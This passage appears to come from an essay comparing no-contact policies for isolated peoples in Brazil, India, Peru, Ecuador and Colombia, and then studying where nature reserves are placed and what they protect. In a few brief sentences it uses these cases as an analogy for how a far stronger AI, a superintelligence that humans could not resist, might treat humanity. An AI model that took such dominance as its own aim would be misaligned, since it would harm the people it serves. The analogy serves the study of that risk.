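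Still, protection came after the killing, and it saved one man but not his people. Because he could have no successors, the ranchers could expect the restriction to end with his death, which limited what they stood to lose. After he died, landowners tried to get the forest back, while Indigenous organisations and public prosecutors asked for it to become a memorial. There was no obvious legal answer, because the restriction on using the land had depended on his being alive.

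### When isolated people come out

The guards who keep outsiders from going in can't stop isolated people from coming out, and the policy doesn't ask them to. To prepare for this, Funai and the health ministry issued a joint order in December 2018 that calls for contingency plans for contact and outbreaks of disease. The aim is to decide beforehand who will travel to the place, which medicines they will carry, how they will avoid bringing an infection and who might be able to interpret. When contact or an outbreak occurs, the two bodies open a situation room, a joint group that collects reports and directs the teams on the spot. Funai leads on relations with the isolated people, and the Indigenous health service, Sesai, leads on medical care.

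In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Brazil's Supreme Court had to order the government to set up a situation room and health barriers for isolated and recently contacted peoples.

Funai used these arrangements at Mamoriá Grande two months after it closed the land. In February 2025 a young man walked out of the forest to the riverside settlement of Bela Rosa, carrying two pieces of wood and apparently asking for fire. Residents tried to show him how a lighter worked. Funai staff took charge of him, and he went back to the forest within about a day. The agency then sent health workers and posted people nearby to stop anyone from following him.

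Even with a plan, health workers can't treat people who have left. Possuelo faced this at the Arara post in 1981, when his staff had antibiotics but the patients were somewhere in the forest. Flu symptoms appear within a few days of exposure and measles symptoms after about ten days to two weeks, so an infected visitor can go home looking well.

### The Awá at Tawari

The Arariboia territory, in the state of Maranhão, covers 413,000 hectares. The Guajajara live there in settled villages, and a group of isolated Awá hunts and gathers in the same forest. Other Awá live in villages and are in regular contact with outsiders. Survival International once estimated that around 100 Awá remained isolated, but nobody has a current count.

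On the morning of 16 November 2026, some of the isolated Awá came near a Funai access-control post and the Guajajara village of Tawari. Servindi's *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (2026) mentions a brief sighting the day before. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples estimated that there were about 20 people but called its information preliminary, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). A later local report, Imirante's *Aproximação de indígenas isolados mobiliza equipes de saúde no Maranhão; entenda* (2026), gives 15. Guajajara villagers filmed adults and children in dense vegetation, some with bows and arrows, wearing feathered headdresses and necklaces.

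Accounts of the food differ. Survival International says that the Awá approached a government team, asked for yams and carried them back into the forest. But Oropeza's *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026) cites the same organisation as saying that the Guajajara offered the yams, and The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026) reports that villagers filmed the Awá accepting food. All of this may have happened, since a post and a village are close together and the visit was not short. The difference matters because a people who come to ask for food are in a different position from a people who come to look and accept a gift.

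An encounter almost certainly took place, because the ministry and Funai both described it. The film is a slightly weaker source because Reuters could not verify where or when it was shot, though it found no older copies online, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Survival International published the pictures on 17 November at the request of the Guardians of the Amazon, an Indigenous group opposed to illegal logging and ranching.

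The government responded the same day. Funai activated its contingency plan for contact and told Reuters that the state was not seeking contact. *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the authorities opened a situation room to manage possible contact and prevent an epidemic, and called in staff from Sesai. The government's note said the policy aims to make it possible for such peoples to stay isolated "if that is their decision". The ministry added that a brief encounter did not mean the group had given up its isolation.

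On 18 November the minister of Indigenous peoples, Eloy Terena, went on a government interview programme to explain the protocols for avoiding forced contact (Imirante, *Ministro dos Povos Indígenas detalha ações de proteção aos Awá-Guajá no Maranhão*, 2026). By 20 November ten health professionals were monitoring the territory. *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) reports that members of the group kept appearing in the days after the first visit. Each visit risked a new infection, so the health teams had to start counting the days again.

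In the most recent news, from 7 December, Imirante's *Governo Federal reforça ações de proteção a indígenas isolados após interação* (2026) reported that a delegation from several federal bodies had visited Lagoa Comprida, another village in the territory, to assess security, health care and the protection of the land. The government was still dealing with the consequences of the earlier visit, which it had neither sought nor expected, three weeks after it happened.

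Nobody outside the group knows why they came. Sarah Shenker, who heads Survival International's work in Brazil, thinks intruders have left them short of food. She told Oropeza that cutting down trees makes the forest drier and more likely to burn, and that the fires kill the game or drive it away. A researcher interviewed for Imirante's *Aparição de indígenas Awá-Guajá acende alerta sobre proteção territorial no Maranhão* (2026) also pointed to scarce resources and invasions. Villagers said the group looked severely thin, according to ynet's *עם קשתות וחיצים* (2026).

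Hunger is consistent with what people saw, and loggers have been active in Arariboia for decades. But the explanation comes from advocates who have long campaigned against those loggers. The reports of thinness come from onlookers, and no doctor had examined the Awá when these accounts appeared. A dry season, a quarrel with another band or a desire for yams could also bring people to a village. Funai made only the more general point that protecting the Awá depends on preserving their territory and fighting invasions.

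The visit may also have been less sudden than it looked, although Survival International said nothing similar had happened with the Awá for some decades. EconoTimes' *Brazil Coordinates Response After Awá Approach in Maranhão* (2026) reports that the government had also opened a situation room in 2025 because of fire risks and approaches by isolated Awá and other groups. That September, Funai teams reportedly pulled fire brigades out of parts of Arariboia because they might meet isolated people. If this is right, officials had to choose between leaving a fire that could destroy the Awá's food and sending in firefighters who could infect them, so staying away also put the Awá at risk.

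On paper, the Awá were well protected. They were on the register, a specialised Funai team was monitoring them, and there was a guard post on the spot and a contingency plan to activate. But these measures hadn't stopped loggers from entering, which is why the Awá came out, if the advocates are right about the cause. Because of the register and the post, they walked up to people who knew what to do, when the first outsiders to meet them might otherwise have been the loggers.

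The yams put the staff in an awkward position. Handing out food could draw the Awá back, as the gifts once left by Funai's attraction fronts were meant to do, but turning away thin people with children would be hard to defend. Villagers don't take orders from Funai in any case, and neighbours often decide what to do before officials arrive. Some years earlier, loggers had surrounded three isolated Awá: two sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa. Awá from a settled community came across them while chainsaws were running nearby and trees were already marked for felling. One of the villagers later recalled telling the three to come along, or the loggers would kill them, and they went. Shenker, who met them at the end of 2015, told Oropeza that they had caught flu and tuberculosis in the forest and had become too weak to hunt.

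## Isolation rules in India, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia

Brazil sends specialists into the forest to find isolated peoples, and then guards access to their land. India, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia also forbid outsiders to enter, but India relies on sea patrols, Peru on a list of reserves, Ecuador on a boundary drawn through an oil region, and Colombia on a national park. These four countries differ even more in what they could gain by breaking their own rules. India would gain almost nothing from North Sentinel Island, while isolated people in Ecuador live among some of the country's richest oil fields.

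### India's regulation of 1956

India closed the lands of the Andaman and Nicobar peoples three decades before Brazil changed its policy. *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette, 1956) allowed the Chief Commissioner, the islands' most senior official, to declare any area inhabited mainly by these peoples a reserved area and forbid others to enter it without a pass. Outsiders also needed permission to trade or acquire land there. Trespassers risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. A notice of April 1957 listed North Sentinel among the reserved islands.

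The regulation restrained settlers and traders much more than it restrained the government. Officials issued the passes, and the Chief Commissioner could redraw the limits of a reserve. He could also give vacant land inside it to outsiders if he thought this was in the public interest. Nothing in the text stopped the administration from seeking contact, which it began doing in 1967.

India has since tightened the rules. An official notice in Andaman Sheekha, a local newspaper, warns tourists that entering a reserve to photograph or film its people can bring up to three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees. The closed area around North Sentinel now extends five kilometres out to sea, and the coastguard and marine police patrol it, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026).

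### The gift visits

The anthropologist T. N. Pandit landed on North Sentinel in 1967 with a party of armed police and naval men. The islanders hid and watched. Pandit recalls in Down To Earth's *Leave the Sentinelese alone* that the party found 18 small huts about a kilometre inland, with fires still burning outside. The visitors left buckets, cloth and sweets. Goodheart (2000) adds in *The Last Island of the Savages* that the police and naval officers took bows, arrows and a painted boar's skull as souvenirs, although Pandit objected.

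A film crew tried to make contact in 1974, accompanied by anthropologists and policemen in padded armour. They left coconuts, pans, a doll and a live pig on the beach. The islanders kept the coconuts and pans, but speared and buried the pig and the doll. They also shot the film's director in the thigh. Such trips became fashionable among officials posted to the islands. According to Goodheart, once a chief commissioner had gone, his deputy and the head of the police wanted to go too.

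From 1981 the administration sent a boat every month or two in the calm season with coconuts, bananas and pieces of iron suitable for arrowheads. The method closely resembled Brazil's attraction fronts and took about as long. On 4 January 1991 some islanders came down to the water unarmed for the first time. That afternoon a young man aimed an arrow at the boat, but a woman pushed his arrow down, and he buried his bow in the sand. A few weeks later Pandit drifted away from his colleagues in the shallows and came face to face with a young islander holding a knife. Pandit told the BBC's *The man who spent decades befriending isolated Sentinelese tribe* that the islander's gesture made it clear he was not welcome.

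The regular gift visits ended in 1996. When Goodheart went to the islands to ask why, officials wouldn't give him a clear answer. In *Just for fun*, Survival International credits a local campaign and pressure from its own supporters. That is plausible, but campaigners have an interest in saying so. The visits had also achieved little. Nobody had got further than handing over coconuts in the surf, and the islanders had hacked at a boat with their adzes at least once.

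Officials in Port Blair, the islands' capital, could also see the results of earlier friendliness. The British arrived in 1858 with orders to treat the Andamanese kindly. They later opened a home for the Andamanese, where 150 babies were born between 1864 and 1870, all of whom died before the age of three. Goodheart gives the Indigenous population of the Andamans as at least 5,000 in 1858 and 460 in 1931. Pandit had seen survivors begging in the bazaar, and he wondered whether the Sentinelese would end up the same way if his visits succeeded.

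The Jarawa, who live on the main island, had accepted gifts from Pandit's colleagues since the 1970s. Around 1998 they began coming out of the forest unarmed, and Pandit says settlers have since taken their honey, crab and fish in exchange for biscuits and taught them to smoke and drink. These events came too late to explain the 1996 decision, but they may have discouraged anyone from reversing it.

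Official missions to the island continued after this change. The anthropologist Anstice Justin took part in them until 2004, and Andaman Sheekha reported on a later trip in which officials threw coconuts into the sea for the islanders to collect. The present policy, which the administration calls "eyes on, hands off", appears in a note of December 2014. The Citizen's *Government Policy is Complicit in the Death of John Allen Chau* argues that officials never put the note into practice and that this encouraged illegal trips.

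### Two illegal landings

In August 2018 India's home ministry lifted a separate permit requirement for foreigners on 29 islands, and The Wire reports that North Sentinel was one of them. The 1956 regulation still closed the island, and another part of the government was still supposed to keep everyone away.

That November John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid six local men $400 to take him there. Their boat changed course several times to avoid the coastguard, according to the London Review of Books' *Travel Restrictions*. The islanders killed him with arrows. Police opened a murder case against "unknown" members of the tribe. The Hindu quotes M. Sasikumar, a government anthropologist, who found the case as distressing as the death. The case did not progress, and the authorities gave up trying to recover the body because another landing would have put the islanders at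 risk.

Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American, reached the island in an inflatable boat on 29 March 2025, after failed attempts in October 2024 and January 2025. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* reports that he blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, went ashore for five minutes, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, and filmed himself. He said he was vaccinated against flu and measles, but he could still have carried other infections. He also said he had never meant to meet anyone directly, which is hard to reconcile with the whistling.

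A fisherman saw him on the way back, and police arrested him two days later. Vikramaditya reported at the time that he got bail on 27 April but could not leave the islands until his case was over. He faced up to five years in prison. He eventually pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 25 days in jail, slightly less than he had already spent in custody, and fined 15,000 rupees (about $161). The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence in North Sentinel Island breach* describes his departure in April 2026. A month later he published the video, having kept copies of the recordings the court made him surrender.

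Patrols missed him on his way in, and he was caught only because a fisherman noticed him. The sentence was a light penalty for someone who wants an audience. Police also arrested two fishermen in the closed waters in February 2026, and the islands' police chief admits that poachers have got inside the five-kilometre limit.

### Arrows, reefs and the value of an island

The islanders' arrows deter private visitors. Islanders killed two poachers in 2006, and a fisherman told Goodheart that he often worked about 200 metres off the beach but never landed. Andaman Sheekha's report on the coconut trip raised the concern that friendlier islanders would be in greater danger, because their hostility had kept poachers away.

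Arrows give the islanders much less protection against a government. In 1981 the freighter *Primrose* ran aground on the island's reef, and a helicopter lifted off the crew. The government later allowed an intrusion for a few tonnes of scrap metal, giving five brothers who ran a scrapyard in Port Blair a permit to salvage the wreck. When islanders shot arrows at them, one of their police escorts fired a few shots into the air. The brothers then worked there on and off for years without trouble, sometimes sleeping on their boat close enough to hear singing on the beach.

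The island has little to offer outsiders. Goodheart points out that it has no natural harbour, that reefs surround it, and that heavy surf closes the gaps in them for more than half the year. Pandit, who knew the islanders best, advised leaving them alone. He cited their vulnerability to epidemics, but also noted that there is no gold, silver, oil or gas beneath their land and that the island has no strategic use. He seems to have thought that the lack of resources strengthened the case for leaving them alone.

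The Jarawa resisted at least as fiercely. They raided villages at night, and Goodheart writes that they rarely missed. But they lived on the main island, among timber and farmland that settlers wanted, and outsiders kept pushing into their reserve. According to The Journal, India plans at least $9 billion of military and port construction elsewhere in the archipelago, which lies beside busy shipping lanes.

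Still, the island's low value doesn't fully explain India's restraint. The Sentinelese have killed Indian citizens and a foreigner, and the state has not punished them. When the Andamanese attacked British work parties in the nineteenth century, the British responded with raids, one of which killed seventy people. India could use far more force than the British could, but has chosen not to. This restraint is relevant to AI because humanity could not drive off a superintelligence by force. India is a strong party that has tolerated injury from a weak one, though over an island it had little use for.

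Nobody can say whether the islanders are thriving or dying out, because a state that keeps its distance can't easily find out. The 2011 census counted 15 of them, the government now estimates 50, and Pandit guesses 80 to 100.

### Peru's reserves and the public-need exception

Peru's Law 28736, passed in May 2006, covers both isolated and recently contacted peoples. A government commission first has to agree that a people exists, and then a second study draws the boundaries of a reserve. Indigenous organisations asked for the Yavarí Tapiche reserve, near the Brazilian border, in 2003, but the government did not create it until 2021. By the end of that year Peru had seven reserves covering about four million hectares.

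Outsiders may not settle inside a reserve, and only the inhabitants' customary activities are allowed there. State agents may enter in emergencies, such as an epidemic or a threat to national security. The culture ministry runs the system with a few dozen protection agents. A reserve lasts only as long as its people remain isolated or recently contacted, so its protection, like that of the Tanaru land in Brazil, depends on the people's condition as well as their claim to the place.

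Peru's law also bans new rights to natural resources, but if a reserve contains a resource whose extraction is a public need, the state may deal with it under other legislation. Unlike Brazil's exception to its no-contact policy, which depends on danger to the isolated group, Peru's exception depends on demand for the resources under the group's land. The ban is therefore weakest where those resources are most in demand.

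Opening a forest can expose isolated people to disease even when the company that opens it does not seek contact, as happened around the Camisea gas field in south-eastern Peru. Shell explored the area in the early 1980s, and its crews cut trails through the forest of the Nahua, who were then isolated. Loggers used these trails, and in 1984 some loggers met four Nahua and took them to the town of Sepahua. The four came home with a respiratory infection. Estimates of the share of the Nahua who died over the following months range from about 40% to 60%.

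In 1990 Peru created a reserve for the Nahua, the Nanti and other groups. In 2000 the government signed a contract for Block 88, about three-quarters of which lies inside the reserve, with a consortium led by the Argentine company Pluspetrol. A 2003 decree banned new resource rights in the reserve but left the existing contract alone, and gas began to flow in 2004. When Congress passed Law 28736, this gas, the most valuable resource in any of the reserves, was already being extracted.

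Pluspetrol then asked to expand. In July 2013, specialists in the culture ministry issued a report with 83 objections and warned that the work could devastate some of the groups. The government withdrew the report almost at once, and the vice-minister responsible for it resigned. The ministry approved the expansion in January 2014, after Pluspetrol changed some of its plans.

Camisea supplies most of Peru's natural gas, which generates well over a third of the country's electricity. Peru did not give it up, which would have been a far greater sacrifice than any India makes at North Sentinel. The company accepted restrictions on where and how its staff worked, and the project has not caused another epidemic on the scale of the one in 1984. But the Nahua have not been well. Health officials who tested them in the mid-2010s found high levels of mercury in more than three-quarters of those sampled,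 and could not establish where it came from.

Peru's record is better in areas with fewer resources to extract. Even there, the boundaries are not secure, because business interests and regional politicians have pressed for a review of the reserves.

### Ecuador and the oil under Yasuní

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in and around Yasuní National Park, in eastern Ecuador. EcoAméricas' *Court finds Ecuador violated rights of isolated tribes* explains that they are related to the Waorani, a larger people whose members began to leave isolation in the 1950s. In 1999 the government declared part of their territory an "intangible zone", permanently closed to oil drilling, mining and logging. It did not set the boundary until 2007, when it enclosed about 758,000 hectares with a ten-kilometre buffer. International IDEA's *Ecuador declared responsible for rights violations against Indigenous Peoples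 in voluntary isolation* (2025) describes the demarcation as late and inaccurate, and notes that drilling sites spread in prohibited areas.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution goes further than the other countries' rules. It bans all extraction on the land of peoples in voluntary isolation and classes violations as ethnocide. But another article lets the National Assembly permit extraction in protected areas if it declares this to be in the national interest. Whether an oil well is legal can therefore depend on whether the surrounding forest counts as the isolated people's land or only as a protected area, even though nomadic groups move between the two.

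Ecuador's best-known attempt at restraint concerned Block 43, also called ITT after its three oil fields, on the eastern edge of the park. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil there in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn. Many people abroad said they wanted the forest spared, but very few governments paid, and by 2013 deposits had reached only around $13 million, less than 0.4% of the price. Correa dropped the offer, and the Assembly declared drilling to be in the national interest.

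Campaigners then collected more than 700,000 signatures for a referendum. The electoral authorities rejected so many of them that the proposal failed, and the Constitutional Court did not allow the vote until 2023. On 20 August 2023, about 59% of voters chose to keep the oil of Block 43 in the ground indefinitely. The field was then producing about 55,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of national output. The government estimated the loss at $1.2 billion a year, about 1% of Ecuador's economy and nine times the budget of Brazil's Funai.

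No other decision in these four countries gave up nearly as much value. The vote has limits as a precedent, though. The ballot question mentioned the oil but not the isolated peoples, and many voters were probably thinking of wildlife, the climate or their distrust of oil companies. The loss also came to less than $70 a year for each Ecuadorian. In Orellana, the province where the field lies and where many people depend on oil for work, most voters wanted drilling to continue.

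The Constitutional Court had given the government one year to withdraw. In January 2024, during a wave of gang violence, President Daniel Noboa suggested postponing the closure so that oil money could help pay for security. The state oil company shut its first well that August, and the government said closing them all would take more than five years. By August 2025, two years after the vote, it had shut about ten of 247 wells, and the field was still producing more than 40,000 barrels a day. At that pace, the work would take almost 25 more years. Closing wells safely takes time, but Ecuador could have stopped pumping long before it finished plugging them.

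### The Inter-American Court's judgment

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had meanwhile heard a case about the same peoples, the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Its judgment, dated 4 September 2024, was the first by an international court on the rights of peoples in voluntary isolation. The court held Ecuador responsible for violating the two peoples' rights to collective property, self-determination, health, food, housing and life, among others. It notified the parties on 13 March 2025 and announced the result the same day in *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025).

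The case also concerned violent deaths in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the 2013 attack, Waorani men killed a number of Taromenane in revenge for the spearing of an elderly Waorani couple, and abducted two young girls. EcoAméricas connects the violence to the growth of oil production in the region. Oil production and violence did increase together, and roads and noise may have made the groups more likely to meet, but feuds between Waorani and Taromenane families are older than most of the wells. The judges did not need to decide whether oil production caused the violence, because a state that has promised to keep others away from isolated people has to restrain their neighbours as well as the oil companies. Amazon Watch's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Condemns Ecuador for Violating Rights of Tagaeri-Taromenane* (2025), a campaign group's account, stresses the finding that Ecuador had failed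 to guarantee the principle of no contact.

The University of Oxford, whose anthropologist Laura Rival gave expert evidence, reports that the judgment makes the no-contact principle the starting point for assessing any state action in these territories. Auz (2025), in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle in the Tagaeri and Taromenane*, focuses on the court's use of the precautionary principle, which requires a state to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. This principle suits isolated peoples particularly well because proving how a drilling site affects them might require contacting them.

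The Court ordered Ecuador to enlarge the closed zone and monitor threats better, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025). Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry* reports that future oil projects and renewals of existing ones must not affect isolated peoples. The judgment also requires Ecuador to end production in Block 43, in line with the referendum (Ecoticias discusses the two together). These orders are legally binding, but the Court cannot close a well itself. It can supervise compliance, ask for reports and embarrass the government. A few months after the judgment, the Court still listed the investigation of the 2003 and 2006 killings as outstanding.

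In July 2025 Noboa merged the environment ministry, which is responsible for Yasuní park, into the energy ministry. Officials who are supposed to keep drillers out of the park now work for the same minister as those who promote drilling.

### Colombia's territory for the Yuri and Passé

The Colombian state has officially confirmed only two of the country's isolated groups, the Yuri and the Passé. They live between the Caquetá and Putumayo rivers, near the Brazilian border. In 1969 a search party looking for a missing trader seized a family there and took them to the mission town of La Pedrera. The authorities let them go home weeks later. The people then disappeared so completely that many Colombians believed they had died out. The historian Roberto Franco compared old records with aerial photographs, and flights over the forest in the early 2010s confirmed the presence of inhabited longhouses.

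Colombia had already created the Río Puré National Park there in 2002, partly to protect these groups. A 2018 decree made no contact a general principle and set up a national system to apply it, including plans for responding if contact occurs. In 2025 the government added a territory of about 1.1 million hectares specifically for the Yuri and Passé, the first of its kind in the country. The territory's rules ban both contact and economic projects.

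Neighbouring Indigenous communities had asked for this for more than a decade. The people of Curare-Los Ingleses and Manacaro watch the rivers that lead to the isolated groups and leave part of their own land unused as a buffer. They know the forest, they stay when governments change, and they have their own reasons to keep miners out. Brazil's Funai also relies on neighbours for information, but in Colombia the neighbours do much of the guarding.

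They have had to, because the state often can't. Armed groups forced park rangers out of the area in 2020, and illegal miners dredge the Puré for gold, using mercury that contaminates the fish. The government gave up little when it created the territory, because the national park already ruled out legal mining over most of it. The gold is valuable, but it goes to people who ignore the law, and Colombia would have to spend money and risk lives to stop them.

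### The four regimes compared

Among these four countries, the rule has held best on the island that nobody else wants.

| Country | What the rule forbids | Who enforces it | Main exception | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (North Sentinel) | Landing, or coming within 5 km | Coastguard and police | Official passes; land allotted in the public interest | Almost nothing |
| Peru | Settlement and new resource rights in reserves | Culture ministry, with a few dozen agents | Resources of public need | Timber and possible oil, but not the Camisea gas |
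| Ecuador | All extraction in the closed zone | Government ministries and park rangers | National interest, in protected areas | On paper, oil worth about $1.2 billion a year; by August 2025, only a small part of it |
| Colombia | Contact and economic projects in the 2025 territory | Park service and neighbouring communities | Emergency plans if contact occurs | Little legal income; the cost of removing armed miners |

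## Where nature reserves are placed and what they protect

North Sentinel is a single island, so its low value to outsiders might be a coincidence. Nature reserves offer a far larger sample of roughly 300,000, and researchers can compare the land inside them with similar land that governments left open to farmers, loggers and builders.

### From Yellowstone to the Wilderness Act

People protected sacred grounds and hunting areas for thousands of years before the modern conservation movement began. Rodrigues and Cazalis (2020), in *The multifaceted challenge of evaluating protected area effectiveness*, date that movement to the mid-1800s. They write that the early reserves served to preserve beautiful landscapes or control access to valuable resources.

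Yellowstone, in the Rocky Mountains, became the model. The United States government claimed most western land and was selling it or giving it to settlers. In March 1872 Congress withdrew about two million acres from sale and settlement to create a park "for the benefit and enjoyment of the people". Anyone who settled there afterward was a trespasser. Congress gave the park no money until 1878.

The bill's supporters had to persuade Congress that it would lose little by creating the park. Ferdinand Hayden, a geologist who had surveyed the area the year before, reported that it was too high and cold for farming and unlikely to contain valuable minerals. The Northern Pacific Railroad, which hoped to carry tourists there, also backed the park. The historian Alfred Runte later argued that Congress repeatedly chose national parks this way, taking scenic land that had no other use. Some historians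 answer that politicians call land worthless to get a bill passed, whatever they think of it, though the argument evidently helped in either case.

Other reserves had more practical purposes. New York State set aside forest in the Adirondack mountains in 1885, partly because merchants feared that logging would dry up the rivers feeding the Erie Canal. Scientists wanted places where they could study nature without interference. Switzerland opened a national park for this purpose in 1914, and Russia soon began a network of strict reserves called zapovedniks, which in principle exclude hunters, herders and tourists.

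The US Wilderness Act of 1964 is nearly as strict and covers a much larger area. It bans permanent roads, motor vehicles, buildings and most commerce, though people may visit on foot or horseback. It first protected about 9 million acres and now covers more than 110 million, over half of them in Alaska. Congress made exceptions for some uses of the land. Ranchers could continue existing grazing, prospectors could file new mining claims until the end of 1983, and the president may still approve reservoirs.

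The idea that nature deserves protection for its own sake entered international law late. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) declares that every form of life warrants respect regardless of its worth to people, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity opens by recognising nature's intrinsic value. Humanity would want a much stronger AI to share this reason for reserves more than any other, because the other reasons, such as scenery, recreation and clean water, are benefits to the party that holds back. But large reserves that depend on this reason alone are hard to find, because the same land nearly always supplies some of those benefits too.

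### How to count what a reserve gives up

The forgone value of a reserve is what its land would have earned in its best other use, after costs. If a forest holds a million dollars' worth of timber but felling and hauling it would cost $1.2 million, whoever protects the forest gives up nothing. The forgone value can increase later if someone builds a road nearby or timber prices rise.

A formal version appears in Earle Grupp, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Protected Area Policies in the European Union*. For each plot of land, let *v* be the yearly economic value that protection would end, Δ*e* the yearly ecological gain, and *c* the yearly cost of running the reserve. A planner who weighs all of these equally protects the plot if

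Δ*e* − *v* − *c* > 0.

However, the European Union (EU) leaves the choice of land to its member states, which consult widely. In France a local committee that may include farmers and hunters helps to draw up each reserve's plan. These people bear the losses, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Local officials may therefore count only a fraction (1 − α₁) of the ecological gain. They also get some political credit, α₂, for announcing a reserve, which Earle Grupp and colleagues call a "green glow". The officials' sum is

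(1 − α₁)Δ*e* − *v* − *c* + α₂.

Suppose local officials count a fifth of the ecological gain and add 15 for the political credit they get from each new reserve. With invented numbers for a farmed valley and a ridge that nobody uses, their calculation and one that counts the full ecological gain lead to opposite conclusions.

| Option | Δ*e* | *v* | *c* | Planner's sum | Local officials' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
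| Stop farming in the valley | 150 | 100 | 10 | 40 | −65 |
| Strictly protect the ridge | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Call the valley a reserve but let farming continue | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The planner protects only the valley. The officials protect the ridge and may also put up a sign in the valley, but neither step changes anything. A target such as 30% of all land gives them more reason to do this, because every hectare counts equally towards it.

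A government that cares about nature may still choose cheap land for its reserves. With a fixed budget, it may be able to buy ten ridges for the price of one valley, and some of the ridges may hold rare species or come under threat later. But a reserve on land without other uses is little evidence of whether the same government would protect land that had valuable ones.

### High, steep and far from the road

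Conservationists have long complained that governments protect "rock and ice". In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in the 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of protected land. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and recorded each square's elevation, slope, distance from roads and cities, suitability for farming, and the number of species in the surrounding region. For each country, they then fitted a regression to predict from these features which squares lie inside a reserve. If a country had placed its reserves at random, none of the features would have helped predict where they were.

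| Feature of the land | Countries whose reserves favour it | Countries whose reserves avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Far from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Steep | 107 | 25 |
| Far from cities | 107 | 33 |
| High | 88 | 52 |
| Poor for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Rich in species | 50 | 80 |

The remaining countries in each row had no clear pattern. The result for farmland could be due to chance, but the others are too lopsided. The average predicted probability of protection from the regressions was 24% for protected squares and 8% for unprotected squares.

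Joppa and Pfaff also compared reserves within each country's network. National parks and stricter reserves (IUCN categories I and II) tended to be higher, steeper and more remote than reserves that allow more use. These reserves were on steeper land in 67 countries and on gentler land in 28. Governments thus tended to apply their strictest rules to the land least in demand.

These counts show the direction of the bias better than its size, since Brazil and a small island state each count once. There are also exceptions, such as the US system of wildlife refuges, which mainly serves breeding birds and favours low, fertile land. Joppa and Pfaff found no link between the bias and national income or population density, so poverty doesn't explain why some countries choose marginal land.

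Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas* reports that places with extreme climates, rugged ground and infertile soil are overrepresented in protected areas relative to their share of the land. One of its examples is the Northeast Greenland National Park, most of which is ice.

*Private protected areas exhibit greater bias towards unproductive land* (Sharma, Jones and colleagues, 2025) improved on the global studies by comparing Australian private reserves only with other private land, and public reserves only with other public land. Both kinds were disproportionately on land with little potential for farming, private reserves more so. Remoteness doubled the odds that private land was a reserve, but raised the odds for public land by only 18%. Private owners chose places that had many threatened species but were in little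 danger of being cleared.

Australia also expanded its reserves quickly while adding little protection for threatened species. According to *Beyond area* (2026), it raised the protected share of its land from 12.1% to 22.3% between 2010 and 2022. Over the same years, the share of a typical threatened species' range inside reserves rose from 20.5% to 23.3%. Placing the new reserves at random on unprotected land would have raised that share by roughly nine percentage points instead of three. In 2022, 160 species still had less than 1% of their range in a reserve.

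On Borneo, where palm oil and timber companies have cleared much of the lowland forest, most protected land is in rugged highlands that no one can use profitably yet. *Comparing expedient and proactive approaches to the planning of protected area networks* acknowledges the beauty and wildlife of these reserves but concludes that, for now, their legal status does little to save habitat.

### Comparing like with like

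If reserves are in places that few people want, their forests will look healthy even if the protection does nothing. An invented example shows how much location can matter. A region has 1,000 square kilometres of reserve and 1,000 of unprotected forest. Without protection, farmers clear 2% of upland forest and 30% of lowland forest in a decade. Protection halves both rates.

| | Upland | Lowland | Forest cleared |
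|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 900 km², 1% cleared | 100 km², 15% cleared | 24 km² |
| Unprotected | 200 km², 2% cleared | 800 km², 30% cleared | 244 km² |

Matching compares each piece of the reserve with unprotected land of the same kind. Without protection, farmers would have cleared 2% of the reserve's 900 square kilometres of upland and 30% of its 100 square kilometres of lowland, or 18 + 30 = 48 square kilometres. They cleared 24, so the reserve saved 48 − 24 = 24 square kilometres. A simple comparison, which ignores the kind of land, gives 244 − 24 = 220, about nine times as much. If the government had protected 900 square kilometres of lowland and 100 of upland, the same rules would have saved 136.

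Real studies match land on many features. They often combine these features into a single score, the estimated probability that a piece of land would become a reserve, and then pair protected and unprotected land with similar scores. But researchers can match only on what they have measured. If officials avoided land where they knew a road was coming, and the researchers didn't know about the road, the reserve will still look more effective than it is. The same will happen if loggers who can't enter the reserve cut nearby forest instead.

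*Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* reports that reserves in the Brazilian Amazon lost about half a percent of their forest between 2000 and 2004, while unprotected land lost more than 5%. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* puts the effect of protection at about 2% for 2000–2008, after matching reserves with similar unprotected land. Protection did reduce deforestation there, but much of the raw gap came from where the reserves were located.

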